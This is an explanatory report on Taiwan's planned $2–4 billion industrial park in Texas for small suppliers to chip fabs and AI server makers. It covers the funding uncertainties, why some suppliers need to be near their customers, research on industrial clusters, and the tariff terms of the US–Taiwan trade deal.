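# Taiwan's plan for a $4 billion industrial park in Texas for chip and AI server suppliers

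## What did Taiwan announce in October 2026?

Taiwan plans to develop industrial parks in the United States, starting in Texas, for small Taiwanese manufacturers that supply chip factories and AI computer makers. Taiwan's economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, described the plan in an interview that Bloomberg published on October 16, 2026, and his ministry issued a statement the same day. An industry association is to raise an estimated $2 billion to $4 billion per park from private businesses, while the government helps with loan guarantees, visas and land. As of December 6, 2026, neither the association nor the ministry appears to have named a site, an investor or a tenant.

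### The companies and institutions involved

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes chips that other companies design. One of its largest customers is Nvidia, the dominant seller of AI chips. Most of TSMC's fabs, the plants that make chips on silicon wafers, are in Taiwan, but the company has also been building in the United States. Taipei Times (2025) reported that production of Nvidia's Blackwell chips had begun at TSMC's plant in Phoenix, Arizona. In July 2026 TSMC raised its planned US investment to $265 billion, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). The plan now includes 12 facilities for making chips and packaging them, which means mounting finished chips and connecting them to external circuits.

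Foxconn, known in Taiwan as Hon Hai Precision Industry, assembles electronics for other brands. A growing part of that work is AI servers, which are computers built around AI chips and installed in racks in data centers. Foxconn and several of its Taiwanese competitors already have plants in Texas.

Neither TSMC nor Foxconn makes everything that goes into its product. An AI server needs power supplies, cooling systems, circuit boards, connectors and a chassis, and much of this comes from smaller firms (Ehsan, 2026, *Taiwan Is Planning $4 Billion Industrial Parks in Texas for Nvidia's Suppliers*). A fab also buys materials and services from outside. The parks are for these small suppliers, which here means small or medium-sized firms that sell parts, materials or services to a fab or a server maker. TSMC and Foxconn can afford to build abroad on their own, and they are doing so.

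The Ministry of Economic Affairs, which Kung leads, supports the plan and would help suppliers deal with American officials. The Taiwan Electrical and Electronic Manufacturers' Association (TEEMA) is to raise the money, and it was working on parks in Texas and Arizona months before Kung's interview.

Young Liu, the chairman of Foxconn, is TEEMA's most visible spokesman on the parks. Reports differ on his post at the association. Taiwan's Central News Agency called him its chairman in June, in 中央社's *劉揚偉：TEEMA科學園區招商3大產業 美國最快年底明朗* (2026), and again in July, in 中央社's *劉揚偉：TEEMA科學園區助中小企業海外發展 盼達3目標* (2026). An English-language report in October said he chaired TEEMA's "Supervisory Committee", which is probably a mistranslation of the Chinese title. In either role, he is a leading figure in the association that would build the park, and his company is among those that would gain most from having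 suppliers nearby.

### What Kung and the ministry said

Taipei Times' *Taiwan planning US industrial parks with private funding, government aid* (2026) is the fullest English account of the interview and the ministry's response. Kung told Bloomberg that the parks would help smaller suppliers of TSMC, and of AI server makers such as Foxconn, set up operations in the United States. The government had more than one American site in mind and would start with a complex in Texas, but Kung did not say how many sites there would be.

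He offered the suppliers loan guarantees, which are promises to repay a lender part of a loan if the borrower defaults. He also offered help in dealing with federal and local officials on matters such as visas and land. The offer came nine months after a US–Taiwan trade deal under which, according to the US Department of Commerce, Taiwanese companies are to invest at least $250 billion in the United States.

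Kung also said that the park would be open to Americans. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan raising $4 billion to build industrial park in Texas* quotes him on a supply chain "that can also be joined by American firms and local workers". He gave no terms, so it is unclear whether American tenants would pay the same rent as Taiwanese ones, or whether the association would reserve any space for local firms. He described Taiwan's loan guarantees as being for suppliers that operate in the parks, but did not say whether American suppliers would qualify.

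The ministry issued a statement within hours of Bloomberg's report. It said that private businesses would fund the parks with government assistance, that TEEMA would be the government's partner, and that each park would cost $2 billion to $4 billion. Bloomberg had also reported that land in Texas was already secured. When reporters asked about this, the ministry neither confirmed nor denied it and said it would provide details later.

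Much of this was already policy. In December 2025, Kung told reporters that the government's role in overseas science parks was to help coordinate resources and that it respected companies' own choices, according to 張 of the Taiwanese financial news site Anue. Liu had named Texas and Arizona as locations by June 2026. The October announcement seems to have added that Texas would come first, given a price, and had a minister present the parks to an international audience as a national project.

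Most of the parks' intended tenants supply Nvidia only indirectly. They sell to TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, or to Foxconn and its competitors, which build servers around those chips. Bloomberg presented the parks as a way to build a complete supply chain for Nvidia and other AI hardware companies, and headlines elsewhere shortened this to parks for "Nvidia's suppliers". Nvidia would benefit from a more reliable supply chain, but Ehsan notes that none of Nvidia, TSMC or Foxconn has made a commitment to the parks.

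T.H. Tung, the chairman of Pegatron, a server maker that competes with Foxconn, commented on the plan on the day of the announcement. *台企赴美設廠如何整合* (吳, 2026) reports that he compared it to the "Q bus" of Quanta, another Taiwanese server maker, and spoke of letting companies follow the cluster.

### What the $4 billion figure means

Reports on October 16 gave three different dollar figures. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, wrote that Taiwan was raising "at least $4 billion" through TEEMA for an industrial park in Texas. Ehsan wrote that the first complex would cost "up to" $4 billion. The ministry gave a range of $2 billion to $4 billion for each park.

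The last two agree. If a park costs between $2 billion and $4 billion, then $4 billion is the most that the first one should cost, and Ehsan attributes the same range to Kung. "At least $4 billion" presents that maximum as a minimum. Tom's Hardware applied the figure to a single site, though it would fit two parks, which would cost $4 billion to $8 billion at the ministry's prices, and the government does want more than one. The ministry's range is more reliable because it comes directly from the government body that supports the plan and matches what Kung said.

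The $4 billion is the ministry's estimate of what the park would cost, not an amount already raised. A headline saying Taiwan is "raising $4 billion" could suggest more than the ministry's statement supports.

The ministry said private businesses will fund the park, although some Taiwanese coverage that day suggested the state would. 吳, for example, described the government as planning to raise billions of dollars for parks in America. Nothing Kung or the ministry said implies that Taiwan's budget will include $4 billion for the park, but the loan guarantees could still cost the public money if borrowers default. Taipei Times reported that the guarantees are for suppliers that move into the park. The October statements did not address whether the government would also back TEEMA's own borrowing to build it.

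The money had not been raised when the plan was announced. Less than a month earlier, *Taiwan firms keen on investing in US manufacturing* (Chuang, 2026) reported that TEEMA would complete its plans for Texas and Arizona by the end of 2026 and then begin soliciting investment. On that schedule, the association had not yet started to ask for money when Kung gave his interview. It may have asked members informally about investing, but neither Kung nor the ministry named an investor or gave a sum already pledged.

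It is also unclear what the $2 billion to $4 billion would cover. It might pay only for the land, roads, power and water connections and shared buildings. A small supplier would then still have to finance its own plant, and total investment in the site would be well above $4 billion. The figure might also include the tenants' factories, or even their machinery, in which case $4 billion would pay for a working cluster. The top of the range is twice the bottom, which suggests that the planners have not decided how big the site will be or what it will contain.

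Four billion dollars is about 1.5 percent of TSMC's planned American investment, and roughly what Nvidia takes in every four days, based on the quarterly revenue of $96.22 billion that Ehsan cites. Quanta alone has won approval to spend $973 million on server assembly, so a park at the low end of the range would cost about as much as two such projects. The sum is modest for the industry's largest companies but a lot for an association to collect from private businesses, particularly if many of the contributors are the small firms that the park is supposed to help.

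### What is settled, and where the plan stands

The table shows the plan as of December 6, 2026. The middle column gives what Kung or the ministry has stated, unless it names another source.

| Matter | On record | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Texas first | The city or county, and the plot |
| Land | Bloomberg reported it as secured; the ministry promised details later | Who holds it, and on what terms |
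| Number of US parks | More than one | How many; Arizona is the other state that TEEMA has discussed |
| Cost | $2 billion to $4 billion per park | What the figure includes |
| Funding | Private, with TEEMA expected to raise it | The investors, and any amount raised |
| Government help | Loan guarantees; assistance with visas and land | The size and terms of the guarantees |
| Tenants | Small suppliers, with American firms welcome | Names and numbers |
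| Customers | TSMC and AI server makers are the intended buyers | Any contract or commitment |
| Timetable | Plans complete by the end of 2026, according to Chuang | Dates for construction and opening |

Land is the detail most likely to change this assessment, because a secured plot would be the first hard evidence that the project has moved beyond planning. It would also settle how far the park will be from the factories it is meant to serve. But "secured" can describe anything from a completed purchase to an option that lapses if the buyer does not act, and the ministry did not rule out any of these possibilities in its answer.

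In the seven weeks after the announcement, neither the ministry nor TEEMA appears to have published the promised details. *台廠伺服器進德州 投資逾70億美元* (林, 2026), published by a Taiwanese news site on November 30, surveyed the Taiwanese supply chain in Texas without mentioning the park. It cited the research firm TrendForce in putting the commitments of five server makers at more than $7 billion. The omission is only weak evidence that the park still had no named site or first tenant, since the article was about large companies, but either would have been an obvious thing to include.

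The plan itself has changed less than the circumstances around it. On October 15, the day before Bloomberg's story, TSMC's management said only that "Texas is one" of its options outside Arizona, and announced no investment there. 林 reported that by the end of November the company was evaluating a $22.6 billion plant in Brazos County, in the east of the state. If TSMC builds the plant, the park will have a second kind of customer nearby, in addition to the server makers. Also in November, Texas elected a new governor, Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who campaigned on pausing approvals for new data centers until communities have stronger protections. Such a pause would not apply directly to a park of parts makers, but data centers buy the servers that use those parts.

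TEEMA's silence so far is consistent with its own timetable. In June, Liu said the plans for Arizona and Texas could become clear by the end of the year at the earliest, and that the aim was to carry them out within a year, according to 中央社. Chuang's report in September gave the same deadline for completing the plans. If TEEMA meets it, the site and the terms for investors should be public around the turn of the year, and fundraising would start after that.

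## Why would small suppliers need to be near the factories they serve?

Many small suppliers would not need to be nearby. A connector weighs a few grams, and its maker can fly a crate of them from Taipei for a small fraction of their value. Suppliers of sulfuric acid have more reason to be close, because a tanker of it is heavy and dangerous, and so do companies that repair gas lines, because their technicians have to be in the building. The benefit of a site in Texas depends on what a small supplier sells and whether it sells to a fab or a server maker, because the two buy very different things.

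### What a fab buys

A fab builds chips in layers, repeatedly etching and cleaning the wafer's surface. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Overview Of The Semi Industry And Its Approach To Chem Mgmt* (2020) lists acids and bases used for this, including sulfuric acid, hydrofluoric acid and ammonium hydroxide. These chemicals typically do not remain in the finished chip, so the fab uses them up and needs more every day. They are also corrosive, and traces of metal picked up in transit can make them useless.

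TSMC could not find qualified American suppliers when it prepared its Arizona fab, so it shipped chemicals from Taiwan, according to Macquarie Bank research summarized in Zafar's *TSMC’s US Chipmaking Costs Can Be 30% Higher*. For sulfuric acid, the freight cost more than the acid. That expense is the clearest reason to have a chemical plant nearby, though the shipments also show that a fab can run on acid from across the Pacific if it has to.

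A fab uses so much nitrogen, oxygen and argon that gas companies build plants next door to extract them from the air. Linde agreed to build, own and operate such plants for a new fab in Phoenix, at a cost of about $600 million (Linde, 2021). In July 2026 it announced another $1 billion investment in two more units beside the three already there. These suppliers must be close, but they are large companies that build beside the customer's fab, so a park would do little for them. Being close also doesn't guarantee good supply. *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025) describes an outage at Linde's plant that sent impure gas into TSMC's Arizona fab and cost TSMC millions of dollars in scrapped wafers.

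Spare parts are a more likely business for a small firm. Seals, ceramic pieces and metal fittings wear out inside a fab's machines, and TSMC runs a program in Taiwan that helps local firms learn to make them. TSMC tests each new part in its own production machines. The company says the program, which had 12 suppliers by February 2026, has halved the time it takes to develop and approve parts. TSMC also gives these firms money and engineering help, which probably explains much of the improvement.

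TSMC imports most of the spare parts it uses in Taiwan, so a fab evidently does not need every parts maker nearby. TSMC's *2025 Sustainability Report* puts the local share of those parts at 45.3 percent, compared with 65.5 percent for what it calls indirect raw materials. At its overseas sites, which include fabs in Arizona, China and Japan, the local share of indirect raw materials was 35.6 percent. TSMC wants to raise that share to 52.5 percent by 2030, which should create openings for suppliers abroad.

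Parts cleaners have a stronger reason to be near the fab. The process that deposits material on wafers also coats the inside of the machine. Technicians remove the coated parts and send them to an outside shop, which strips them, sometimes applies a new protective layer, and returns them to be reinstalled. The parts have to travel both ways, and the fab has to own extra sets to use while they are away.

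Maintenance crews and cleanroom builders need to be nearby because they work on site. MKS's *Semiconductor Fab Utilities Overview* describes the systems a cleanroom depends on for ultrapure water, gases, exhaust and air. TSMC puts each engineering job out to tender separately instead of hiring one general contractor, according to Patel and colleagues, which leaves room for specialists. Taipei Times reported in 2022 that one specialist, Marketech, had doubled its American team to more than 100 people because of TSMC's move. Taiwan Puritic, a gas-equipment firm with annual sales of less than NT$10 billion (then about $326 million), had also followed TSMC. Much of this work ends when the fab opens, though, so these contractors may prefer an office and workshop near the site to a factory in a park.

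### From bare chassis to tested rack

GIGABYTE's *Server Manufacturing Levels* explains the numbered levels that server makers use for stages of assembly, though companies define them differently. At level 6, the server is a chassis with a motherboard, a power supply, cooling parts and basic connections. To turn it into a complete server, level 10, workers add AI chips, memory, storage and network cards, load the firmware and run the server under heavy load to find faults. In a liquid-cooled server, they also fit cold plates, which draw heat from the chips, and couplings for the coolant hoses.

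At level 11, workers install servers in a rack with network switches and power distribution units. They route and label the cables, connect the pipes that distribute coolant, check for leaks, and test flow, pressure and power. At level 12, they join several racks into a cluster.

Small suppliers can sell into every stage, but the parts added early are usually the easiest to ship. Connectors and bare circuit boards pack tightly and are worth a lot for their weight. The chassis is an exception, since an empty one is mostly air. Car makers have the same problem with exhaust systems. A supplier told Automotive Logistics that their shape fills trucks so poorly that short distances save a lot of money. Another Automotive Logistics article reports that Honda's North American plants usually get seats and other large parts from within 30 miles.

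Suppliers of cooling parts also benefit from being nearby, because the shape of their parts depends on the layout of a particular server and a leak may appear only when the whole rack is running. It is then worth paying for an engineer who can arrive the same day with a new fitting. ASUS describes its system based on Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack as entirely liquid-cooled, and says that testing a single server is no longer enough. The same design is "cableless" and modular, which suggests less work for cable makers inside the rack, although operators still need cables between racks.

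The table assesses each item by its weight, hazard, urgency, customization and need for engineers on site. The conclusions are rough inferences, and a large enough order could change several of them.

| Item | What matters most | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Connectors and bare circuit boards | Light and valuable for their weight | Asia, by air if urgent |
| Power supplies | Heavier, but fairly standard | Asia, with some stock in Texas |
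| Chassis and empty racks | Bulky, and revised with each server design | Nearby |
| Cold plates, hoses and coolant pipes | Custom, and leaks need an engineer quickly | Nearby for fitting and repair; simple metal pieces can travel |
| Cables | Light, but cut to length for a given rack | Either |
| Acids and solvents | Heavy, hazardous and easy to contaminate | Nearby, once the fab buys enough |
| Nitrogen, oxygen and argon | Huge volumes | At the fab |
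| Spare parts for fab machines | Mostly light, but urgent when a machine stops | Asia, with stock near the fab |
| Parts cleaning | Frequent round trips | Nearby |
| Maintenance and cleanroom work | Engineers on site | Nearby |

Suppliers can often deliver quickly from a nearby warehouse without building a factory there. Swagelok's *Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a parts supplier's pitch to fabs, stresses local stock and quick delivery, and a firm can offer both while keeping production in Asia. Tariffs, however, favor making parts locally. Ehsan notes that parts makers near American assembly plants would be less exposed to them. Storing imported parts in a local warehouse does not reduce that exposure.

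### The cost of goods on the water

Distance ties up money in parts that are still on their way. The amount follows from a simple formula:

**stock in transit = daily use × days in transit**

Suppose, for illustration, a server maker uses $1 million of a part every day. If the part takes 30 days to arrive by sea, $30 million of it is always in transit. If it comes by truck from a nearby plant in one day, $1 million is in transit. Moving production close to the customer therefore frees $29 million.

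But it frees that money only once, and the yearly saving is much smaller. At 8 percent interest, financing $29 million costs $2.32 million a year, or about 0.6 percent of the $365 million the server maker spends on the part. If production in Texas costs even 1 percent more than in Taiwan, the extra cost outweighs the saving on stock. For a light part, air freight would provide most of the same benefit, because three days in transit would mean only $3 million of stock.

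The bigger risk is that parts become obsolete or turn out to be faulty while they are in transit. If Nvidia revises a design or a tester finds a bad batch, a month's supply may already be at sea, whereas a one-day truck journey would put only a day's supply at risk. If the customer pays only on delivery, the supplier also has to finance the stock in transit, which is harder for small firms because they usually borrow on worse terms.

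Evidence from the car industry suggests that parts have fewer defects when suppliers are closer to the factories they serve. Bray, Serpa and Colak (2019), in *Supply Chain Proximity and Product Quality*, compiled failure rates for 27,807 car components and the locations of 529 component factories and 275 assembly plants. They estimated that a tenfold increase in distance, such as from 100 to 1,000 miles, raises a component's expected defect rate by 3.9 percent. They also found that quality improves more slowly when the factories are far apart.

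If that relationship held all the way from 80 miles to the roughly 8,000 miles between Taiwan and Texas, parts from Taiwan would have about 8 percent more defects than parts made 80 miles away, or 108 in every 100,000 instead of 100. That would matter in an expensive AI rack, but a supplier that opens a new plant with inexperienced workers could easily add more defects than it avoids by being closer.

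### Who moves first?

A supplier that would do better near its customers may still be right to stay at home. In another illustrative example, a plant that purifies chemicals costs $24 million a year to run, however much it sells, and each fab it supplies brings in $10 million a year after the cost of materials. The plant loses $14 million a year with one customer and $4 million with two, and becomes profitable only with a third. Even if everyone would prefer to have the plant, no fab can buy locally until it exists, and no sensible owner will build it until three fabs are likely to buy.

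Macquarie found that chemical suppliers hesitated to move to the United States because they doubted that American fabs would buy enough, Zafar writes. TrendForce's *TSMC Supply Chain Delays US Fab Setup* (March 2024), which relays a report by Nikkei Asia, named Topco Scientific, LCY Chemical and Chang Chun among the suppliers that had put off American plans after TSMC and Intel slowed their own. Semiconductor Digest reported that few if any American producers had announced new capacity for the main fab chemicals, even though supply barely matched demand, because margins were low relative to the cost of a plant.

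Large companies solve the problem with contracts. Linde, for example, had a long-term agreement before it built in Phoenix. The buyer can also share the risk, as TSMC does in its spare-parts program in Taiwan. TSMC subsidizes a supplier's equipment, and after five years the supplier buys the equipment back. The more parts TSMC has used by then, the lower the price, down to a minimum of 30 percent of the original cost.

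A park can bring many suppliers to one place at the same time, which lowers each one's risk of being alone there, though it cannot create orders. TEEMA could ask suppliers for commitments that bind only if enough others sign, but the chemical plant in the example would still need orders from its three fabs. Makers of server parts are in a better position because their customers already have factories in Texas.

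### Sharing what one small firm cannot afford

A plant needs some things at almost any size: permits, a safety system, waste treatment, a testing laboratory, someone who understands American employment law. Suppose they cost $10 million. For a company with $5 billion in annual sales, that is 0.2 percent of one year's revenue. For a company with $50 million in sales it is 20 percent, which would probably end the discussion. If 20 such companies shared a larger set of facilities that cost $40 million, each would pay $2 million, or 4 percent of its sales. That is still a lot of money, but a bank might lend it. (The figures are again illustrative.)

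Gas companies already spread costs in this way. Air Liquide's *Semiconductors* describes a plant being built next to a chipmaker's site in Boise, Idaho, that will also sell to other customers in the region. Because one large buyer justifies building the plant, smaller buyers get a supply they could not have paid for alone.

However, sharing only works if tenants need the same things. A firm that cleans fab parts with acid needs special drains and wastewater treatment that a firm bending sheet metal into server chassis doesn't. If the park serves both TSMC's suppliers and Foxconn's, their common needs may be limited to roads, electricity, housing and help with paperwork. If the park is only half full, either the tenants or the investors would also have to cover the cost of the empty half.

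### What research on clusters has measured

Economists have long suspected that factories become more productive when they are close to one another, but this is hard to test because companies choose good locations to begin with. *Identifying Agglomeration Spillovers* (Greenstone, Hornbeck and Moretti, 2010) gets around this problem by using a real estate magazine's reports of where companies decided to put large new plants and which counties narrowly lost. It compares factories that already existed in the winning counties with factories in the runner-up counties, where productivity had previously followed a similar trend.

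Five years after the new plant opened, factories in the winning counties produced 12 percent more than those in the runner-up counties from the same labor, equipment and materials. The gain varied widely, and some counties lost. Labor costs also rose, which offset part of the benefit.

*Propagation and Amplification of Local Productivity Spillovers* (Giroud, Lenzu and colleagues, 2024) re-examined 47 of these openings, from 1982 to 1993, with a broader sample of factories and found an average gain of 4 percent. That figure is an average over the whole period after the opening, while the earlier study's 12 percent is for the fifth year. Averaged over the whole period, Greenstone and colleagues' main estimate was also just under 5 percent. The gain shrank with distance, from 4.3 percent within 50 miles of the new plant to 2.7 percent between 50 and 100 miles, and beyond that it was statistically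 indistinguishable from zero.

A third study, *Agglomeration Spillovers and Persistence* (Patrick and Partridge, 2022), also compared counties that won a plant with similar ones that did not, but found little evidence that the average heavily subsidized plant makes its neighbors more productive. Clustering probably does have benefits in some places, but a government cannot count on getting them just by subsidizing a factory.

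None of these studies examined a park for small foreign suppliers. They measured how one very large plant affected factories that were already there. The park would instead bring small suppliers to factories, most of which arrived first. The gains also seem to have come from shared workers and know-how. Greenstone and colleagues found larger effects where industries hired from the same pool of workers, and a new site abroad would start without that pool.

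Less favorably for the park, neither Greenstone and colleagues nor Giroud and colleagues found that buying from or selling to the new plant explained the productivity gains. But cheaper freight and faster repairs might not show up in their results. As Greenstone and colleagues point out, quick local service can lower a factory's costs without changing how much it produces from the same labor and machines. The findings are therefore little help in judging whether a Texas chassis maker would save its customer money on freight.

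Cliff Hou, a senior TSMC executive quoted by Patel and colleagues, credits the company's success in Taiwan to suppliers that can provide anything it needs "within an hour". Ehsan writes that a Texas park would put parts makers between the Arizona fabs and the server assemblers. But even El Paso, at the western tip of the state, is more than 400 miles from Phoenix, so the park would be far from TSMC's existing American fabs. Whether it would be close to the server makers depends on the site.

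## How did the US–Taiwan trade deal lead to industrial parks?

The United States and Taiwan committed to industrial parks on American soil in a trade deal signed on January 15, 2026. Kung had already discussed overseas science parks with reporters a month earlier. The deal made the parks part of a bargain over tariffs and tied them to two very large sums of money.

The two governments have no formal diplomatic relations, so the offices that act as their embassies signed a memorandum of understanding. The law firm Thompson Hine (2026) noted that the governments had not released the full text. The terms below come mainly from the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Fact Sheet* and statements by Taiwanese officials.

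### What each side promised

The United States agreed to cut its general tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20 percent to 15 percent, according to Focus Taiwan (2026). The 15 percent is a ceiling that includes a product's ordinary duty, so the total tariff on a part with an ordinary duty of 4 percent would be 15 percent, not 19.

In return, Taiwanese companies are to invest at least $250 billion of their own in American production of chips, energy and AI. Taiwan's government is also to provide at least $250 billion in credit guarantees for additional investment by Taiwanese firms. The guarantees are meant to help bring the whole chip supply chain, including small suppliers, to the United States.

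Many people have added the two sums together, but guarantees are not spending, and they cost the government little if borrowers repay. A company that builds a $10 million plant using a $6 million guaranteed loan has invested $10 million, not $16 million. The combined $500 billion figure appears in the headline of an article by the news outlet NTD, *US, Taiwan Reach $500 Billion Chips Deal* (2026), and Kung himself has used it, according to 吳.

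The two sides also describe the guarantees differently. In the American fact sheet, Taiwan guarantees "at least" $250 billion, while Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun, who presented the deal for Taiwan, spoke of "up to" that amount, according to Focus Taiwan (2026).

The fact sheet covers the parks in a single sentence, which commits both governments to establish "world-class industrial parks" in the United States but gives no number, location, budget or date. *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, published by the Office of the United States Trade Representative in February, gives Taiwan more of the responsibility, saying it "promises to work with the United States" to establish them. Neither document mentions American funding for the parks.

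### How the chip tariff terms work

Chips fall under different rules from most goods. Section 232 of a 1962 trade law allows the United States to tax imports on national security grounds, and the deal sets out how any such tariff would treat Taiwanese chipmakers. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) reports that there is already a 25 percent tariff on semiconductors, but that American data centers are exempt. The Trump administration has been planning a broader tariff, which it had not issued by November 26, when Taiwan's cabinet described the state of the talks in 台灣好新聞's *美公布「結構性產能過剩」301條款調查結果 政院：台稅率為最低級別「15％不疊加」* (2026).

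The deal gives a Taiwanese company that builds chip plants in the United States a duty-free import quota, which works as follows:

1. During the approved construction period, the company may import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity without paying the chip tariff.
2. Once the plant is complete, it may import up to 1.5 times the new capacity.
3. During construction, it pays a reduced rate on anything above the quota. Cheng has put the above-quota rate at 15 percent or less, including the ordinary duty, according to 謝 (2026), in *美國「232調查」 鄭麗君：無人機獲15%不疊加為全球最低*.

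Suppose a chipmaker ships 60,000 wafers a month from Taiwan to American customers and is building a plant in Texas that can process 20,000 a month. During construction, it can import 50,000 wafers a month duty-free and pays a 15 percent duty on the other 10,000. If each wafer is worth $10,000, the duty comes to $15 million a month. If the company didn't build the plant and faced a tariff of, say, 25 percent on all 60,000 wafers, it would owe $150 million a month.

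When the plant opens, the quota drops to 30,000 wafers a month, but the plant now makes 20,000, so the company can still supply 50,000 a month without paying the tariff. If its customers still want 60,000, it imports 40,000 and pays duty on 10,000 of them, as before (assuming the reduced rate still applies). To supply more wafers duty-free, it would have to build more capacity in the United States.

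The fact sheet does not define capacity or say how often the quota renews, so the monthly wafer count in this example is an assumption. Accounts of Kung's remarks differ on how the quota is calculated. 吳 reported 2.5 times the amount a company invests, while Taipei Times' *Taiwan firms plan new US investment* (2026) reported 2.5 times its American production capacity. The second version matches the fact sheet and is probably right. In June, Cheng said she wanted to settle the quotas and a list of exemptions before any new chip tariff began, and that until they were settled, "the later the better" for the tariff, according to 中央社's *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇* (2026).

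### Which incentives reach a small supplier?

The import quota is for companies that make chips. A firm that sells connectors, acid or cleaning services has no chipmaking capacity, so it earns no quota however much it invests in Texas. Under the fact sheet's wording, assembling servers would not earn a quota either. Small suppliers benefit only indirectly, if a chipmaker builds a fab because of the quota and then buys from them.

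The cut in the general tariff does reach small exporters, but it gives them a reason to stay at home. Suppose a part costs $100 to make in Taiwan and $118 in Texas. With a 20 percent tariff, the Taiwanese part costs an American buyer $120, so the Texas plant wins. At 15 percent, the Taiwanese part costs $115 and the supplier has no reason to move. (This ignores freight and any duty on the materials that the Texas plant imports.)

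The general rate applies to traditional industrial and farm goods, which make up a little over 20 percent of Taiwan's exports to the United States. Taiwan negotiated Section 232 treatment for chips, computers and related products, which its cabinet says make up more than 70 percent. A small supplier's tariff may therefore depend on how customs officers classify its part.

Cheng has also said that companies that invest in the United States would not pay the chip tariff on related raw materials. This could matter to small firms, because a supplier in Texas might save money on materials it imports from Taiwan. But she did not say which materials qualify or whether a parts maker would count as an investor. In late November, Taiwan was still asking for the same exemption for polysilicon, the raw material for silicon wafers.

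Loan guarantees and parks help a small supplier more than any of the tariff terms do, because a firm with 200 employees may be unable to borrow enough or buy American land by itself. The government cannot order such a firm to move, so it has to make moving cheaper to deliver the "full" supply chain mentioned in the fact sheet. Kung explained the parks this way in September, when he said they would lower the cost of entry by letting large companies bring small ones with them, according to 吳.

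### Court rulings and changing rates

Taiwan and the United States expanded the tariff terms into an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade in February. Taiwan agreed to reduce or remove 99 percent of its tariff barriers and plans to buy $84.8 billion of American energy, aircraft and power equipment between 2025 and 2029. The United States exempted 2,072 Taiwanese products from the general tariff, so they face only the ordinary duty, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan signs trade deal with U.S. to cut tariffs, open markets*.

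That same month, the US Supreme Court struck down the legal basis for the general tariff. The Trump administration has since been rebuilding the tariff under other laws, and the rate has changed several times, as the table shows. The table draws on the cabinet's account and on 張 (2026), in *美301調查出爐！對台稅率最高15% 貿易代表署列台灣｢不合理行為及政策｣*.

| Stage | General US tariff on Taiwanese goods | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
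| Before the deal | 20% | National emergency declared in April 2025 |
| Agreed in January 2026 | 15%, including ordinary duty | The same |
| After the ruling, until July 24 | 10%, plus ordinary duty | Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, a temporary power |
| Since July 24 | 10%, including ordinary duty | Section 301 of the same act, over forced labor |
| Proposed on November 25 | 15%, including ordinary duty | Section 301, over excess factory capacity |
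| Possible if talks go badly | 25% | The same |

Taiwanese exporters now pay a lower tariff than their government negotiated. The November proposal would raise it back to 15 percent, but only after a public hearing on January 25, 2027. The proposal exempts semiconductors, and the cabinet says the court ruling does not affect the January memorandum or the Section 232 terms. Some of those terms already apply to other goods, including car parts and drones.

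Taiwan's legislature has yet to vote on the trade agreement or the memorandum. Cheng said on November 26 that the government would submit them together after the United States completes the excess-capacity case, 謝 reported. Opposition parties, which have a majority in the legislature, raised concerns in January about the scale of the investment. Scholars quoted by 廖 (2026) in *國會若否決台美協議恐遭美加稅 學者示警：301稅率無上限* warned that rejection might lead to higher American tariffs, because Section 301 sets no maximum rate.

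In the excess-capacity case, American officials listed state-led industrial clusters and government-backed financing among Taiwan's unreasonable practices, according to 張. Yet in January the same administration had asked Taiwan to provide both in the United States. The two positions are compatible if the American objection is to the factories' location, though a Taiwanese official might reasonably consider that distinction self-serving.

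### How much of the $250 billion have companies pledged?

Twenty Taiwanese firms pledged $35 billion in May 2026 at SelectUSA, a US government summit for foreign investors. In early September, Kung said that companies were planning to invest another $20 billion, mainly in the chip supply chain and AI servers. He said the new figure came from an assessment of which companies other than TSMC might want to invest more (Taipei Times, *Taiwan to announce at least US$20bn in US chip investments*, 2026).

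Together these plans come to $55 billion, or 22 percent of the $250 billion. In July TSMC announced a further $100 billion, which would raise the total to $155 billion, or 62 percent, if both governments count all of it as new investment under the deal. Neither appears to have published a running total, so it is hard to say how close the pledge is to being met. Kung counts the $20 billion toward the combined $500 billion, which makes progress toward the target even harder to check.

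Construction can also lag far behind a plan. Taiwan's economics ministry approved $44 billion of TSMC's American investments between December 2020 and September 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *Economics Ministry approves US$44B in TSMC U.S. investments since 2020* (2026). That is about a sixth of the $265 billion the company plans to invest. Chip plants take years to build and companies can seek approval in stages, so the gap is not evidence of bad faith. But if TSMC invests slowly, the orders that would support small suppliers in a new park will also come slowly.

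### Are companies moving because of tariffs or customers?

US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who says he led the negotiations, gives tariffs much of the credit. In a September interview, he summed up the planned chip tariff as "If you build here, you don't pay" and said the deal called for Taiwan to move 40 percent of its chip production to the United States. Cheng had called that goal "impossible" in February. 謝 reported that a week after Lutnick's interview, President Trump told a Republican gathering that Taiwan should pay 50, 100 or even 200 percent to sell chips in America.

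Xiang Ligang, who heads a Chinese technology industry alliance, complained to the Global Times that Washington was using access to its market as leverage over where companies make chips, according to Ma (2026) in *US plan for broader chip tariffs would deepen protectionism*. The Global Times is Chinese state media and has an obvious interest in portraying Taiwan as coerced, but Xiang and Lutnick more or less agree on this point.

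Kung attributed the extra $20 billion to demand for AI. He cited a forecast by SEMI, a chip industry association, that global semiconductor revenue would reach $1 trillion in 2026 and $2 trillion by 2030. SEMI had previously expected revenue to take until 2030 to reach $1 trillion. Kung argued that this growth means Taiwanese companies have to expand both at home and abroad. He also has an interest in this explanation, because his government must defend the deal to a skeptical legislature, which is easier if companies are investing by choice rather than under threat.

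The likeliest explanation is that AI demand accounts for most of the expansion and that the threat of tariffs has shifted some of it to the United States. Demand alone does not explain why companies are building there, since much of Kung's argument would apply equally to a new fab in Taiwan. Tariffs cannot explain how the move began, because the approvals for TSMC date back to 2020, more than four years before Trump's general tariffs. Cheng's wish to delay the chip tariff suggests that her government takes the tariff threat seriously.

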